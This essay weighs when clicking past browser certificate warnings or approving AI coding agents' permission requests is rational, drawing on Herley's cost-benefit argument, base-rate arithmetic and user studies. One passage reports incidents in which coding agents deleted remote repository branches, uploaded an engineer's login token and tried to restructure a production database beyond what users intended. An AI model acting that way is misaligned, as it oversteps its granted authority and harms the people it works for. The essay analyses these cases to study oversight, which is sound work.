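# When ignoring a security warning is rational, and whether the same holds for AI agents' approval requests

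## Warnings, false alarms and the cost of considering them

A security warning interrupts a person before an action that may be dangerous and lets them stop or go on. Web browsers have shown such warnings for decades, and people have clicked past many of them. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that those people are often right, because following security advice is a greater burden on them than the attacks are. AI agents now show a similar message, the approval request, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Whether it makes sense to click past a warning or approve a request without checking depends on how often the danger is real, how likely the person is to spot it, how much harm it would do, and how much time and effort checking takes.

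### A certificate warning

When a web address begins with HTTPS, the browser encrypts the traffic and checks that the server belongs to the named site. The server proves this with a certificate, a digital document signed by a certification authority (an organisation that the browser trusts to vouch for sites). If the check fails, the browser halts the connection and shows a certificate warning, which fills the page in place of the site.

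*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the warning that Chrome adopted in 2014. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) Under the heading "Your connection is not private", one sentence warns visitors that attackers might be trying to steal their information from the site, such as passwords, messages or credit cards. A bright blue button lets the visitor leave the site. The link to continue to it stays hidden until the visitor clicks "Advanced", which also opens a more technical explanation. The standard explanation, given in Felt's *Update SSL error "detail" strings*, is that the server could not prove its identity, possibly because of a misconfiguration or an attacker intercepting the connection. Google's help page *Check if a site's connection is secure* quotes the same heading and attributes it to a problem with "the site, the network, or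 your device".

So the visitor learns that something is wrong, but not whether anybody is attacking. The browser usually can't determine that either. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) explains that browsers show an error page with no way through when an attack is certain, and offer a choice only when the alarm might be false. Some of the warnings that people can click past have nothing to do with an attacker. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will show a full-page warning after 15 March 2027 on any site whose certificate depends on a type of certificate authority key that Google is retiring. An honest site that has not replaced its certificate by then will trigger the warning on every visit.

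What the visitor has to decide is whether someone between their computer and the site is reading or altering the traffic, and whether that would matter. Felt and colleagues list what an informed person would weigh:

- how far they trust the network they are on (airport Wi-Fi deserves less trust than most)
- how sensitive their data on that particular site is
- whether the site normally works properly

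A warning is more likely to be real on a reputable site such as a bank's, because a bank is unlikely to misconfigure its server. Some people in earlier interviews thought instead that they could ignore a warning on a bank's site because banks have good security.

### An approval request

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads, writes and runs code on a user's behalf. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a typical approval request. The request is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) and contains a description, "Run the test suite", the command, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command; approve it and not be asked again for this family of commands; approve it and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place; or refuse.

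The user has to decide whether the command does what they wanted and nothing they would regret. `npm test` nearly always does, but it runs whatever script the project has named "test", and the request doesn't show that script. If the user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves that answer as a rule and applies it to later sessions in the same code repository.

Some commands do go badly wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's incident log: one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live production database. No attacker was involved in these cases. Each agent was carrying out a user's request and went further than the user intended.

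Unlike a certificate warning, which appears when a check fails, an approval request mostly depends on the kind of action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, while commands on a built-in read-only list generally run without a request. (Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default instead.) OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes different rules for its agent Codex, which asks before leaving its sandbox (a walled-off part of the machine), using the network, or running commands outside a trusted set. In both products, these requests can appear when nothing looks suspicious.

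### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

Suppose that 1 event in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a detector flags 99% of the dangerous events and only 1% of the safe ones. That sounds like an excellent detector. Ten million events then come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

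Of 100,098 warnings, 99 are true, or about 1 in 1,000. The detector is wrong about safe events only rarely, but there are so many safe events that its rare errors swamp its successes. In general, if b is the fraction of all events that are dangerous (the base rate), t the fraction of dangerous events that the detector flags and f the fraction of safe events that it flags, the share of warnings that are true is

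q = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, and people are bad at doing it by intuition. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a patient tests positive. The chance that the patient has the disease is about 1%, which Axelsson admits surprised him too.

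Axelsson then applied the formula to software that watches a computer network for intruders. He imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that catches every intrusion can flag no more than about 1 safe event in 100,000. If it flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true. Catching more intrusions hardly raises the true share, which depends mostly on f. In the example above, raising t from 99% to 100% moves the true share from 1 in 1,011 to 1 in 1,001, whereas cutting f from 1% to 0.1% moves it to about 1 in 100.

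(The phrase "false alarm rate" causes endless trouble here. It can mean the share of safe events that set off an alarm, which is 1% in the example, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 99.9%.)

Even when most alarms are false, an alarm still carries information. A flagged event in the example is about 99 times as likely to be dangerous as an event picked at random. The rate f can also be lower than 1%. Browsers also warn about sites on a list of known malware and phishing pages, and Akhawe and Felt describe false alarms from that list as rare enough to neglect.

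Approval requests that depend only on the type of action are the opposite extreme. An agent that asks about every shell command flags all the dangerous ones and all the safe ones, so t and f are both 1 and the formula reduces to q = b. A request is then exactly as likely to be a true alarm as a command is to be dangerous. Exempting harmless commands raises q somewhat.

### When considering a warning pays

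A true share of 1 in 1,000 sounds damning, but it does not by itself show that people should ignore the warnings. That depends on four quantities:

- q, the true-alarm share: the fraction of the warnings or requests shown that concern a real danger.
- d, the catch rate: the chance that a person who considers a truly dangerous case stops it. (This is a fact about the person, and separate from the detector's t.)
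- L, the loss: the harm done if a dangerous action goes ahead, in money or time.
- c, the cost of heeding: the time, interruption and lost work that considering one warning or request takes. It includes the lost visit when a cautious person turns back from a perfectly good site.

Considering a warning pays when

q × d × L > c

To see why, take a person who considers N warnings. The cost is N × c. Of the N warnings, N × q are true, the person stops a fraction d of those, and each one stopped saves L. The saving is N × q × d × L, and dividing both sides by N gives the rule. Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even share, the value of q at which considering a warning only just pays for itself:

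break-even share = c / (d × L)

Suppose considering a warning takes 10 seconds, the person's time is worth $20 an hour, a successful attack costs $500, and the person always recognises a real danger (d = 1). Ten seconds cost about 5.6 cents, which is about 1/9,000 of $500, so considering warnings is worthwhile if at least 1 in 9,000 is real. For the detector described earlier, about 1 in 1,000 is real, which is well above that threshold. Considering each of its warnings costs 5.6 cents and saves 49 cents on average, even though 999 in 1,000 are false alarms.

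If the person instead recognises only one real danger in ten, the break-even share rises to 1 in 900, the average saving falls to 4.9 cents, and the same warning is no longer worth considering. An argument based only on the number of false alarms is therefore incomplete.

The quantities also depend on each other. Felt and colleagues report that Chrome users responded to half of all certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds. At $20 an hour, that time is worth a little over a cent, which would lower the break-even share to roughly 1 in 43,000 if d stayed at 1, which is hard to believe. A message that arrives after the harm has a catch rate of zero. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the most important flaw in Chrome's old practice of labelling unencrypted pages "Not Secure" once the connection had already exposed the user.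 Since October 2026, Chrome by default asks every user before it makes such a connection to a public site.

The rule does not include the number of warnings a person sees. In a trial of that newer warning, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025, *HTTPS by default*) found that the median user saw fewer than one a week. At 10 seconds each, that is less than nine minutes a year. If the warnings are never true, that time is still wasted, though the loss is small. Frequency matters indirectly if seeing many warnings makes people worse at catching the real ones.

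The rule applies to each warning Herley's condition for security advice, that its yearly cost must be less than the harm times the resulting fall in the chance of becoming a victim. It compares looking at warnings with proceeding past all of them without looking. Because it treats L as an average, someone who would be ruined by a single large loss has reason to be more careful than the rule suggests. The rule can also give different answers for different warnings. A certificate warning for a bank's site, seen on airport Wi-Fi, has a higher q and L than one for a neglected hobby site.

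The same calculation can give a quite different result for approval requests. If 1 command in 100,000 were dangerous and the agent asked about all of them, spending ten seconds on each request would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command would cause a loss of more than about $5,600, even for a user who never missed a danger. Few test runs could cause a loss that large, though a command run on a production database might.

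### What "rational" can mean

People who call it rational to ignore warnings may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that ignoring the warning is best for the individual. Here L and c include only the loss and cost to the person choosing. If the bank refunds $450 of the $500 loss, the customer's own L is $50. At d = 1, considering the warning then saves the customer 4.9 cents on average but costs 5.6 cents, so they do better to click through.

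Another claim is that ignoring the warning is best for everyone. L must then include the bank's $450 loss, so reading the warning saves an average of 49 cents and still costs 5.6 cents, and the customer should read it. The $450 is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who chooses. Agents can easily produce externalities too. For example, a developer who approves a deletion without reading the request may destroy colleagues' work. Herley considers costs and benefits hard to weigh for one user and easier for a whole population. That is a good practical reason to use totals, but we can't use a total to determine what is in a particular user's interest.

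The remaining claim, that the person reached the choice by weighing something, is about psychology. Herley also makes this claim, writing that users "perform an implicit cost/benefit calculation". The arithmetic cannot establish it, because a person may click through from habit and happen to make the choice that comes out best in the arithmetic, or think hard and get q wrong by a factor of a hundred. Click counts can't establish it either. Akhawe and Felt note that someone who clicks through may have failed to read or understand the warning, or may have decided that it was a false alarm, and the browser records the same click in both cases. Anthropic's report that users accept 93% of Claude Code's manual requests is just as ambiguous, since careful users who face mostly harmless commands would also accept nearly all of them.

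Someone who weighs the risk will click past a warning on a hobby site but stop at one on a bank's site, while someone acting from habit will click past both.

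## The argument that ignoring security advice is rational

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that people ignore security advice because the burden of following it outweighs the benefit. The two more common explanations are that people are lazy, or that the advice is too hard to follow and better design and more education would fix this. Herley's examples include certificate warnings, but most of his arithmetic is about habits that experts want people to practise every day, such as checking web addresses.

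### Direct losses and the effort of precautions

When a criminal empties a bank account, the bank and the customer together directly lose what the criminal gains. The indirect losses aren't limited to that amount. The bank has to answer worried calls and its reputation may suffer, the victim spends hours dealing with the theft, and millions of people who never have money stolen spend time on precautions. Herley calls these indirect losses externalities, since the criminal doesn't bear them and has no reason to care how large they are.

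Spam is an extreme case. Herley considers a campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,731 of sales. He assumes that 1% of the messages reached an inbox and that each of those took two seconds of the recipient's time. At $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage of the time, the total of 1,944 hours was worth about $28,000, ten times what the spammer took in.

Banks face the same imbalance with phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to trick people into giving up passwords or account details. Herley and a colleague had estimated that phishing cost the United States $60 million a year. Wells Fargo alone had 48 million customers. If a tenth of them needed an employee's help to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million.

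His argument depends mostly on the effort that precautions take. The experts' advice applies to everyone indefinitely, whereas an attack hits a few people, usually once.

### The test

Herley writes p for the fraction of users who fall victim to an attack in a year, and H for the harm that each victim suffers. Advice that lowers p by Δp saves the average user Δp × H a year. If following the advice costs that user ΔCost a year, it does more good than harm only when

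ΔCost < Δp × H

He complains that experts usually apply a much weaker standard and recommend anything that lowers the risk at all, however much time it takes.

His condition is the rule q × d × L > c, added up over a year. If the advice applies N times a year (N links to inspect, say), ΔCost is N × c. As long as attacks are rare, someone who never looks has a yearly chance p of becoming a victim of about N × q. Looking removes a fraction d of that risk, so Δp is p × d. H is the loss L. Substituting these into his condition and dividing by N gives the rule.

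Nobody knows d for most security advice, so Herley often compares the cost of following the advice with all the harm the attack does (p × H). If the cost is higher, the advice isn't worth following whatever d is, because even perfect protection can't prevent more than the total harm. The comparison can't show that advice is worth following, because advice that costs less than the total harm may still prevent too little of it.

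Today's harm is a ceiling only on what further caution could prevent, because it is the harm that remains after the precautions people already take. It doesn't measure how much worse things would be if people dropped those precautions.

### How much time the advice may take

Herley begins with an imaginary attack that hits 1% of users a year and wastes 10 hours of each victim's time. Averaged over all users, the loss is 6 minutes a year, or about one second a day (he prints 0.98 seconds). A precaution that takes each user longer than that a day wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

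He then turns to phishing and calculates the harm in two ways, once in money and once in time.

Annual phishing losses of $60 million, spread over 180 million US adults online, come to 33 cents per person. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that is worth a little under 3 minutes (Herley gives 2.6). Anti-phishing advice that takes more time than that per year is therefore not worth following, even if it stops all phishing and users would otherwise bear all the losses. Herley believed that banks refunded nearly all of them. Elsewhere he values users' time at $14.50 an hour, which would lower the limit to 1.4 minutes.

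To calculate the limit in time, Herley takes an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and assumes that each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average user then loses 0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year, or 0.36 seconds a day. This is the daily limit for advice that removes the whole risk. Herley mistakenly presents it as the limit for advice that halves the risk (d = 0.5), which is 0.18 seconds.

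Experts were telling people to avoid phishing by reading web addresses carefully. A reader has to notice that paypa1.com ends in the digit 1, and that an address beginning www.paypal.com.evil.com belongs to evil.com. Some legitimate addresses also look wrong, such as 365online.com, which the Bank of Ireland used for online banking. Herley supposes that these checks take a minute a day. At that rate, a user spends 365 minutes a year to avoid an expected 2.22 minutes of clean-up, so following the advice takes 164 times as long as the clean-up.

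The comparison is just as lopsided in money. An hour of every US user's time is worth $2.6 billion (180 million users × $14.50 an hour). A minute a day from each user costs $15.9 billion over a year, while the clean-up time is worth $96 million. Herley suggests that experts should think of the user as a professional who bills at $2.6 billion an hour.

The figure of 164 is too high, since each of his comparisons leaves out part of the harm: one counts only the stolen money and the other only the clean-up. Converting the stolen money to time at $14.50 an hour and adding the clean-up gives 3.6 minutes per user per year, and a minute a day is still about 100 times that. Existing caution would change the conclusion only in an extreme case. If everyone were already spending that minute, it would have to be preventing about 99% of all phishing harm to be worth it.

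The one-minute figure is a weaker point because Herley assumes it rather than measuring it. Someone who checks the address only before typing a password into a page they reached through a link might do so twice a week, for two seconds each time, or about three and a half minutes a year. If the check always worked, the time spent would be worth roughly as much as the losses it prevented. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against constant vigilance, but a much weaker one against a quick check at the few moments when it matters.

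### The phishing sum with current figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts crimes reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Phishing and spoofing (posing as a legitimate sender or company) accounted for 191,561 complaints and $215,843,126 in losses in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the civilian population aged 16 and over, outside institutions such as prisons, at 275.7 million in October 2026. Not all of them are online, so the loss per internet user is slightly higher than the table shows.

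The result also depends on what an hour is worth. Average hourly earnings were $38.10 in November 2026, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). High salaries pull that average up. The median wage was $24.51 in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Average Salary in the U.S*, which draws on official data.

| | Herley's figures, at $14.50 an hour | Current figures, average wage | Current figures, median wage |
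|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing losses per year | $60 million | $215.8 million | $215.8 million |
| People | 180 million | 275.7 million | 275.7 million |
| Loss per person | $0.33 | $0.78 | $0.78 |
| Value of an hour | $14.50 | $38.10 | $24.51 |
| Time worth as much as the loss | 1.4 minutes a year | 1.2 minutes a year | 1.9 minutes a year |
| Cost of a minute a day for everyone | $15.9 billion | $63.9 billion | $41.1 billion |
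| That cost divided by phishing losses | 265 | 296 | 190 |

The loss per person has more than doubled, but an hour is also worth more. At the average wage, the time limit falls from 1.4 to 1.2 minutes a year, which slightly strengthens Herley's case, but at the median wage it rises to 1.9 minutes, which slightly weakens it. Both limits are below the 2.6 minutes he published, which he calculated from the minimum wage. I would not read much into the direction of the change. The two loss figures don't show a trend in phishing either, because his is an estimate of all US losses, while the FBI counts only reported losses.

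The choice of which losses to count matters much more. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a phishing email leads a company to wire money to a thief, the loss may be recorded under "business email compromise" ($3.05 billion in 2025), and a theft of personal information may be recorded under "personal data breach" ($1.31 billion). Phishing was the most common complaint of 2025 but made up only about 1% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

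If phishing also caused every loss in those two categories, which is a generous assumption, the harm would be $16.60 per person. That is worth 26 minutes a year at the average wage, or about 4 seconds a day. If reading addresses could prevent every internet crime reported to the FBI, it would justify at most about 2 hours a year, or 20 seconds a day. A minute a day would be worth three times as much as the losses from all of that crime. The claim about the minute therefore holds even on figures that are very unfavourable to it, but the claim that only a fraction of a second a day is justified does not.

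### Passwords

For passwords, Herley relies less on calculation than on the point that much of the advice does nothing against the main threats. Websites commonly tell people to choose long passwords with mixed characters, avoid dictionary words, never write passwords down or share them, change them often and never use one twice. A strong password doesn't protect someone who types it into a phishing site, or whose computer is running a program that records their keystrokes. In both cases d is zero, so no amount of effort is justified. Changing passwords regularly helps only if a thief waits weeks before using a stolen one.

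Strong passwords do help against guessing. But Herley argues that if a site locks an account after several wrong attempts, a six-digit number is enough unless an attacker gets the site's password data and can guess without limit.

The rule against reusing passwords reduces a real risk, since a thief who steals a password from one site may try it at others. But the average user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so obeying the rule would mean remembering almost four times as many passwords.

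Herley estimates that all fraud at the payment company PayPal comes to $8.8 million a year. Spread over 70 million users, that is about 13 cents each, or a minute of minimum-wage time. The estimate is shaky because he quotes a PayPal executive's fraud rate of 41 basis points (0.41%) but uses 0.49%, and because he applies the rate to PayPal's revenue. If the executive meant a share of the payments passing through PayPal, as people in that business often do, the losses would be many times larger.

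### Certificate warnings

Herley knew of no case in which a certificate warning had protected anybody, and concluded that to a good approximation 100% of these warnings are false alarms. If q is zero, considering a warning is never worth the time, however little it takes.

He has two reasons for this besides the lack of known cases in which a warning protected someone. First, nearly all the warnings people see come from honest sites whose certificates have expired, carry the wrong name, or aren't signed by an outside authority. Second, criminals avoid setting off the warnings. A fake site without a certificate doesn't trigger one, and PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, contained almost no sites that used certificates. The few that did had valid ones.

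The evidence from phishing sites doesn't settle the matter, though, because a certificate warning mainly protects people against someone who intercepts the connection to a real site, and a list of fake sites can't show how often that happens. The lack of a known case also doesn't mean there are none. In the example where considering a warning cost 5.6 cents and an attack cost $500, the break-even point was one attack per 9,000 warnings. Someone would have to investigate about 27,000 warnings and find no attack behind any of them to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, and Herley doesn't report such a count.

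If criminals avoid anything that would trigger a warning, as Herley says, the warnings do some good even when every one that appears is false. He accepts that we can't do without certificates. But if everyone learned to click through the warnings, criminals would have less reason to avoid triggering them, and q could rise. Ignoring the warnings may therefore be sensible for one person while other people's caution keeps the attackers out.

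### Average harm and worst-case harm

Experts tend to describe the worst that can happen. If you ignore a certificate warning, an attacker may read your traffic, steal your money and leave you with days of work, but usually nothing happens. Herley points out that the worst-case harm is 1/p times the average harm, where p is the share of users who become victims. For phishing, p is 0.37%, so the worst case is about 270 times the average. An expert who describes only what victims suffer therefore makes the advice sound about 270 times as valuable to the average user as it could be.

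He concludes from this that users understand the risks better than experts do. But his evidence is that users reject the advice, and habit would produce the same behaviour, just as it leads people to click through warnings.

An average over the whole population can also mislead. Someone ten times as likely as the average user to fall for phishing can justify spending ten times as long avoiding it, 3.6 seconds a day instead of 0.36. Herley acknowledges this and recommends aiming education at the people most at risk, for example by showing a lesson to those who have just clicked on a fake phishing link.

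He is more careful than his title suggests. He grants that much, perhaps most, of the advice reduces risk, and objects only to the effort it demands. He thinks advice that gave users more benefit for their effort would have a real chance of persuading them. He wants experts to find out how many people an attack actually harms before they issue advice about it, to put the most important advice first and to withdraw what is out of date. The paper ends with a note that users should not take it as encouragement to ignore security policies or advice.

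He also admits that nobody knows how many accounts criminals break into because of weak, reused or written-down passwords. Without that number, neither he nor the experts can show whether the password rules pass his test.

### What phishing training achieves

Herley asked whether anyone had evidence that users who follow security advice fare better than users who ignore it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that tested part of that question. UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds in 2023.

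The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950 people each. Employees failed a test if they clicked the link in a simulated phishing email. Those in the control group who failed saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups learned that they had fallen for a simulation and received training on how to spot phishing. Two of these groups got a page to read, and two got an interactive exercise. For each format, one group's training covered the specific email that had fooled them.

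The training helped only a little. Averaged over the ten emails the hospital used, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. After adjusting for the choice of email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated the reduction at 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 13.7%). The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy, and training made hardly any difference to the vacation email's failure rate. Over the eight months, 56% of employees failed at least once.

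For this kind of training, 9.5% is a rough estimate of d in the decision rule. Herley used values of 100% and 50%. If the training also reduced real phishing by 9.5%, his allowance of 2.22 minutes a year would fall to about 13 seconds.

The hospital also required all staff to take a general security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found that employees who had finished the course in the past month failed phishing tests about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. This is weaker evidence, because the hospital didn't randomise the course and had no group that had never taken it. A benefit that lasted for years without fading would produce the same result, but that seems unlikely because earlier studies found that the effects of such courses fade within months.

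The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who had received one and not finished it. The exercise may have taught them something, or more careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since people who finished the reading pages did no better than those who didn't. But employees had to answer every question to complete the exercise, so finishing it may be a stronger sign of carefulness than clicking a button at the end of a page.

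The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering employees advice, and most of those who received it did not study it. Someone who applied the advice to every email might do much better than 9.5%, but doing so would take much more time.

A small benefit can also justify training that takes little time. The four trained groups had 15,332 training sessions between them, about one per person, and more than three quarters of the sessions lasted less than a minute. A full minute per session is worth 64 cents at $38.10 an hour. If one real phishing email, as persuasive as the simulated ones, reached each employee over the same eight months, the training would prevent 0.017 clicks per employee. It would then be worth the time if a click cost the hospital more than about $37. If each employee also spent ten seconds on each of the eight test emails, the threshold would rise to about $87. Neither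 figure includes the training company's fee.

A click that lets an attacker into a hospital's network could cost far more than that, though most clicks probably cost nothing. Ho and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is unlikely to be worth the considerable time and effort it takes, but they measured only part of that time and effort, and not the cost of a click.

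## The argument that people weigh costs and risks only in part

Herley inferred from people's behaviour that they weigh costs against benefits, but other explanations fit the same behaviour. One is habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a repeated message. After enough false alarms, people click without taking the message in, and would do so even if it were true. They may also be repeating their first choice without having reconsidered it. Or they may weigh the costs and benefits but badly misjudge the odds, since nobody tells them how often the danger is real.

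Bounded rationality is a position in between, which holds that people respond to some of the costs and risks, overlook others, and fill the gaps with habits and simple rules. Researchers can test this only when they know the best choice, and for real warnings they seldom know what that is.

### A bank account with known odds

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) recruited 150 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to use a simulated bank account for five days. (The title contrasts Herley's view with an old complaint among security experts that users will always pick dancing pigs over security.) The account held up to $5 of real money, and participants kept what was left at the end. Some started with $5 and had to log in once a day to keep it. Others started with $1 and earned another dollar each day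 they logged in.

Each participant learned at the start that the account had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of being "hacked". The instructions made clear that no real hackers were involved. A script picked accounts at random and emptied them. Participants could protect the account with two-factor login, which requires a code sent to the user's phone as well as a password. They were told that this would stop a hack either 50% or 90% of the time. The first round was completed by 125 people. Five days later the researchers invited them to play again with newly assigned odds, and 107 finished the second round.

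The decision rule q × d × L > c fits this game closely. The stated risk takes the place of q, d is the protection, L is the $5, and c is the cost of the participant's time. Redmiles and colleagues valued that time at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of the average wage on Mechanical Turk. At that rate, setting up two-factor login cost about 6.5 cents and each login about 3.9 cents, or 26 cents for the set-up and five logins.

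| Stated risk | Protection | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | $0.025 | −$0.235 |
| 1% | 90% | $0.045 | −$0.215 |
| 20% | 50% | $0.50 | $0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | $1.25 | $0.99 |
| 50% | 90% | $2.25 | $1.99 |

In the lowest-risk condition the benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $5, or 2.5 cents, so two-factor login cost about ten times what it saved. In the highest-risk condition it is 0.5 × 0.9 × $5, or $2.25, nearly nine times the cost. (The script ran every evening, whereas this formula counts the risk once. If every evening's draw used the full stated risk, the benefits would be roughly 12 cents and $3.70, and the best choices would stay the same.)

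The next table shows the percentage of participants who made the best choice, which was to decline two-factor login at the lowest risk and accept it at the highest. The middle column combines the other conditions.

| | Lowest risk | Middle conditions | Highest risk | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 33% | 48% | 63% | 48% |
| Round two | 46% | 58% | 75% | 58% |

Redmiles and colleagues conclude that people choose more rationally when the risk is higher. But people who ignored the risk could produce the same pattern if most of them liked protection. If 65% switched on two-factor login whatever the risk, 65% would choose correctly when it was worth using, and only 35% when it wasn't. Round one looks much like that, with 67% of the lowest-risk participants and 63% of the highest-risk participants switching it on. In round two the figures were 54% and 75%, which does look like a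 response to the risk.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the round-one choices, and in that model people were more likely to choose two-factor login when the stated risk or protection was higher. This is hard to reconcile with the 67% and 63%. Only about 30 people were at each extreme, so chance could explain much of either result.

People's earlier choices predicted their behaviour much better than the risk they faced did. Those who chose two-factor login in round one had 83 times the odds of choosing it in round two (95% confidence interval 21 to 326) compared with those who had not, even though the researchers had reassigned everyone's risk in between. By one measure of fit, the first choice alone explained 35% of the variation in the second. Adding the time people had taken to sign up and log in raised this to 52%, and adding their new risk and starting balance raised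 it to 61%. People who had been slow to log in were slightly less likely to choose two-factor login the next time, as they would be if they took the login time into account.

Redmiles and colleagues describe the repeated choices as anchoring, a tendency to stick with one's first decision. But a stable preference could also lead people to repeat their choices. Someone who dislikes giving out a phone number would decline both times, and would be right to if they disliked it enough. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by randomly assigning people to start with two-factor login on or off and seeing whether they left it that way.

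### What the experiment means for Herley's argument

These results give Herley's account some support, since people seem to have responded to the time that protection took and, less clearly, to the stated risk. But his account doesn't explain the lowest-risk condition, where people took too much protection. Two-thirds of them in round one, and more than half in round two, spent about 26 cents' worth of time to save 2.5 cents. If people generally reject security measures because they have weighed the effort, these participants should have been the first to refuse.

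Perhaps the participants didn't regard three minutes as a cost, or thought the researchers who offered them security wanted them to accept it. Either would make people more careful in an experiment than at home, and would mean their choices depended on things other than the costs and benefits in the formula.

Participants in the experiment were told the odds, which certificate warnings don't state. Even with this advantage, only 48% made the best choice in round one, about what would be expected by chance. Because the odds were given, the experiment can test whether people make good use of risks they know, but not Herley's claim that users understand the risks better than experts do.

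More people chose well in round two. Redmiles and colleagues attribute this to learning, but the improvement may partly reflect who returned, since fewer than ten of the people who had lost money in round one came back.

Redmiles and colleagues also conclude that people struggle to see less obvious risks. Their evidence is that participants with weak passwords were no more likely than others to choose two-factor login. But a weak password was not a risk in this game, because the script did not take passwords into account and participants knew that no real hacker would try to guess them. They were right to ignore password strength here, whatever they might do with a real bank account.

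### Protecting everyone, or only those who gain

Redmiles and colleagues then ask what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered two-factor login to its workers. They suppose that a quarter of workers have weak passwords and a 20% chance of being hacked in a year, that the rest have a 1% chance, and that two-factor login stops half of the hacks. Workers withdraw their earnings weekly, so a hacker can steal at most a week's pay. For every 1,000 workers, the weekly figures are:

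| | Cost | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses two-factor login | $275 | $148 | $126 loss |
| Only those who gain from it use it | $32 | $128 | $96 gain |
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Protecting only the workers who gain from two-factor login keeps 86% of the benefit for 12% of the cost, because most of the benefit goes to people who have both a high risk and a lot of money in the account. A worker who holds $741 and logs in every day gains if the yearly risk of a hack is at least 4.9%. For a worker who holds $52, the risk would have to be at least 68%.

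The loss of $126 is too high even on these assumptions, because the calculation includes the cost of every worker setting up two-factor login again each week. Without that cost, protecting everyone costs about $211 a week and the loss falls to about $63. The estimate of the benefits is probably also too low, since it counts stolen money but not the time victims spend cleaning up.

Redmiles and colleagues chose the 1% and 20% risks arbitrarily and present the result as an example. It isn't a basis for deciding what Mechanical Turk should do, but it shows how a measure that is wasteful when applied to everyone can be well worth it for some. Herley's advice to concentrate on the people most at risk follows the same reasoning. To act on it, a company would have to know who those people are, and the workers themselves may not know whether they are among them.

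### Paying people to take a risk

If people weigh the costs of caution, making caution more expensive should lead them to take more risks. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, tested this by offering Mechanical Turk workers money to download a program and run it for an hour. They didn't explain what the program did, and workers could not tell that it was harmless. The payment rose every week for five weeks.

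| Payment | People who viewed the task | People who ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

A worker who refuses gives up the payment, so the payment is part of c. Refusing always prevents the harm, so d is 1, and refusing is worthwhile when q × L exceeds the payment. If an infected computer would cost its owner $100, running the program for one cent makes sense only if the chance of infection is below 1 in 10,000, which is very optimistic for an unexplained program from a stranger. Raising the payment from one cent to ten made no difference, and people responded to higher pay only when it reached 50 cents.

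The workers who ran the program for 50 cents or a dollar also rated such programs as more dangerous than workers who ran it for less did (2.9 against 2.4 on a five-point scale). This fits the idea that people who see more danger want more money to accept it. But Christin and colleagues didn't assign the payments at random, and higher pay attracted different people. The share of survey respondents from developed countries rose from 9% at one cent to 23% at a dollar. Some of the change in behaviour may therefore come from the change in participants.

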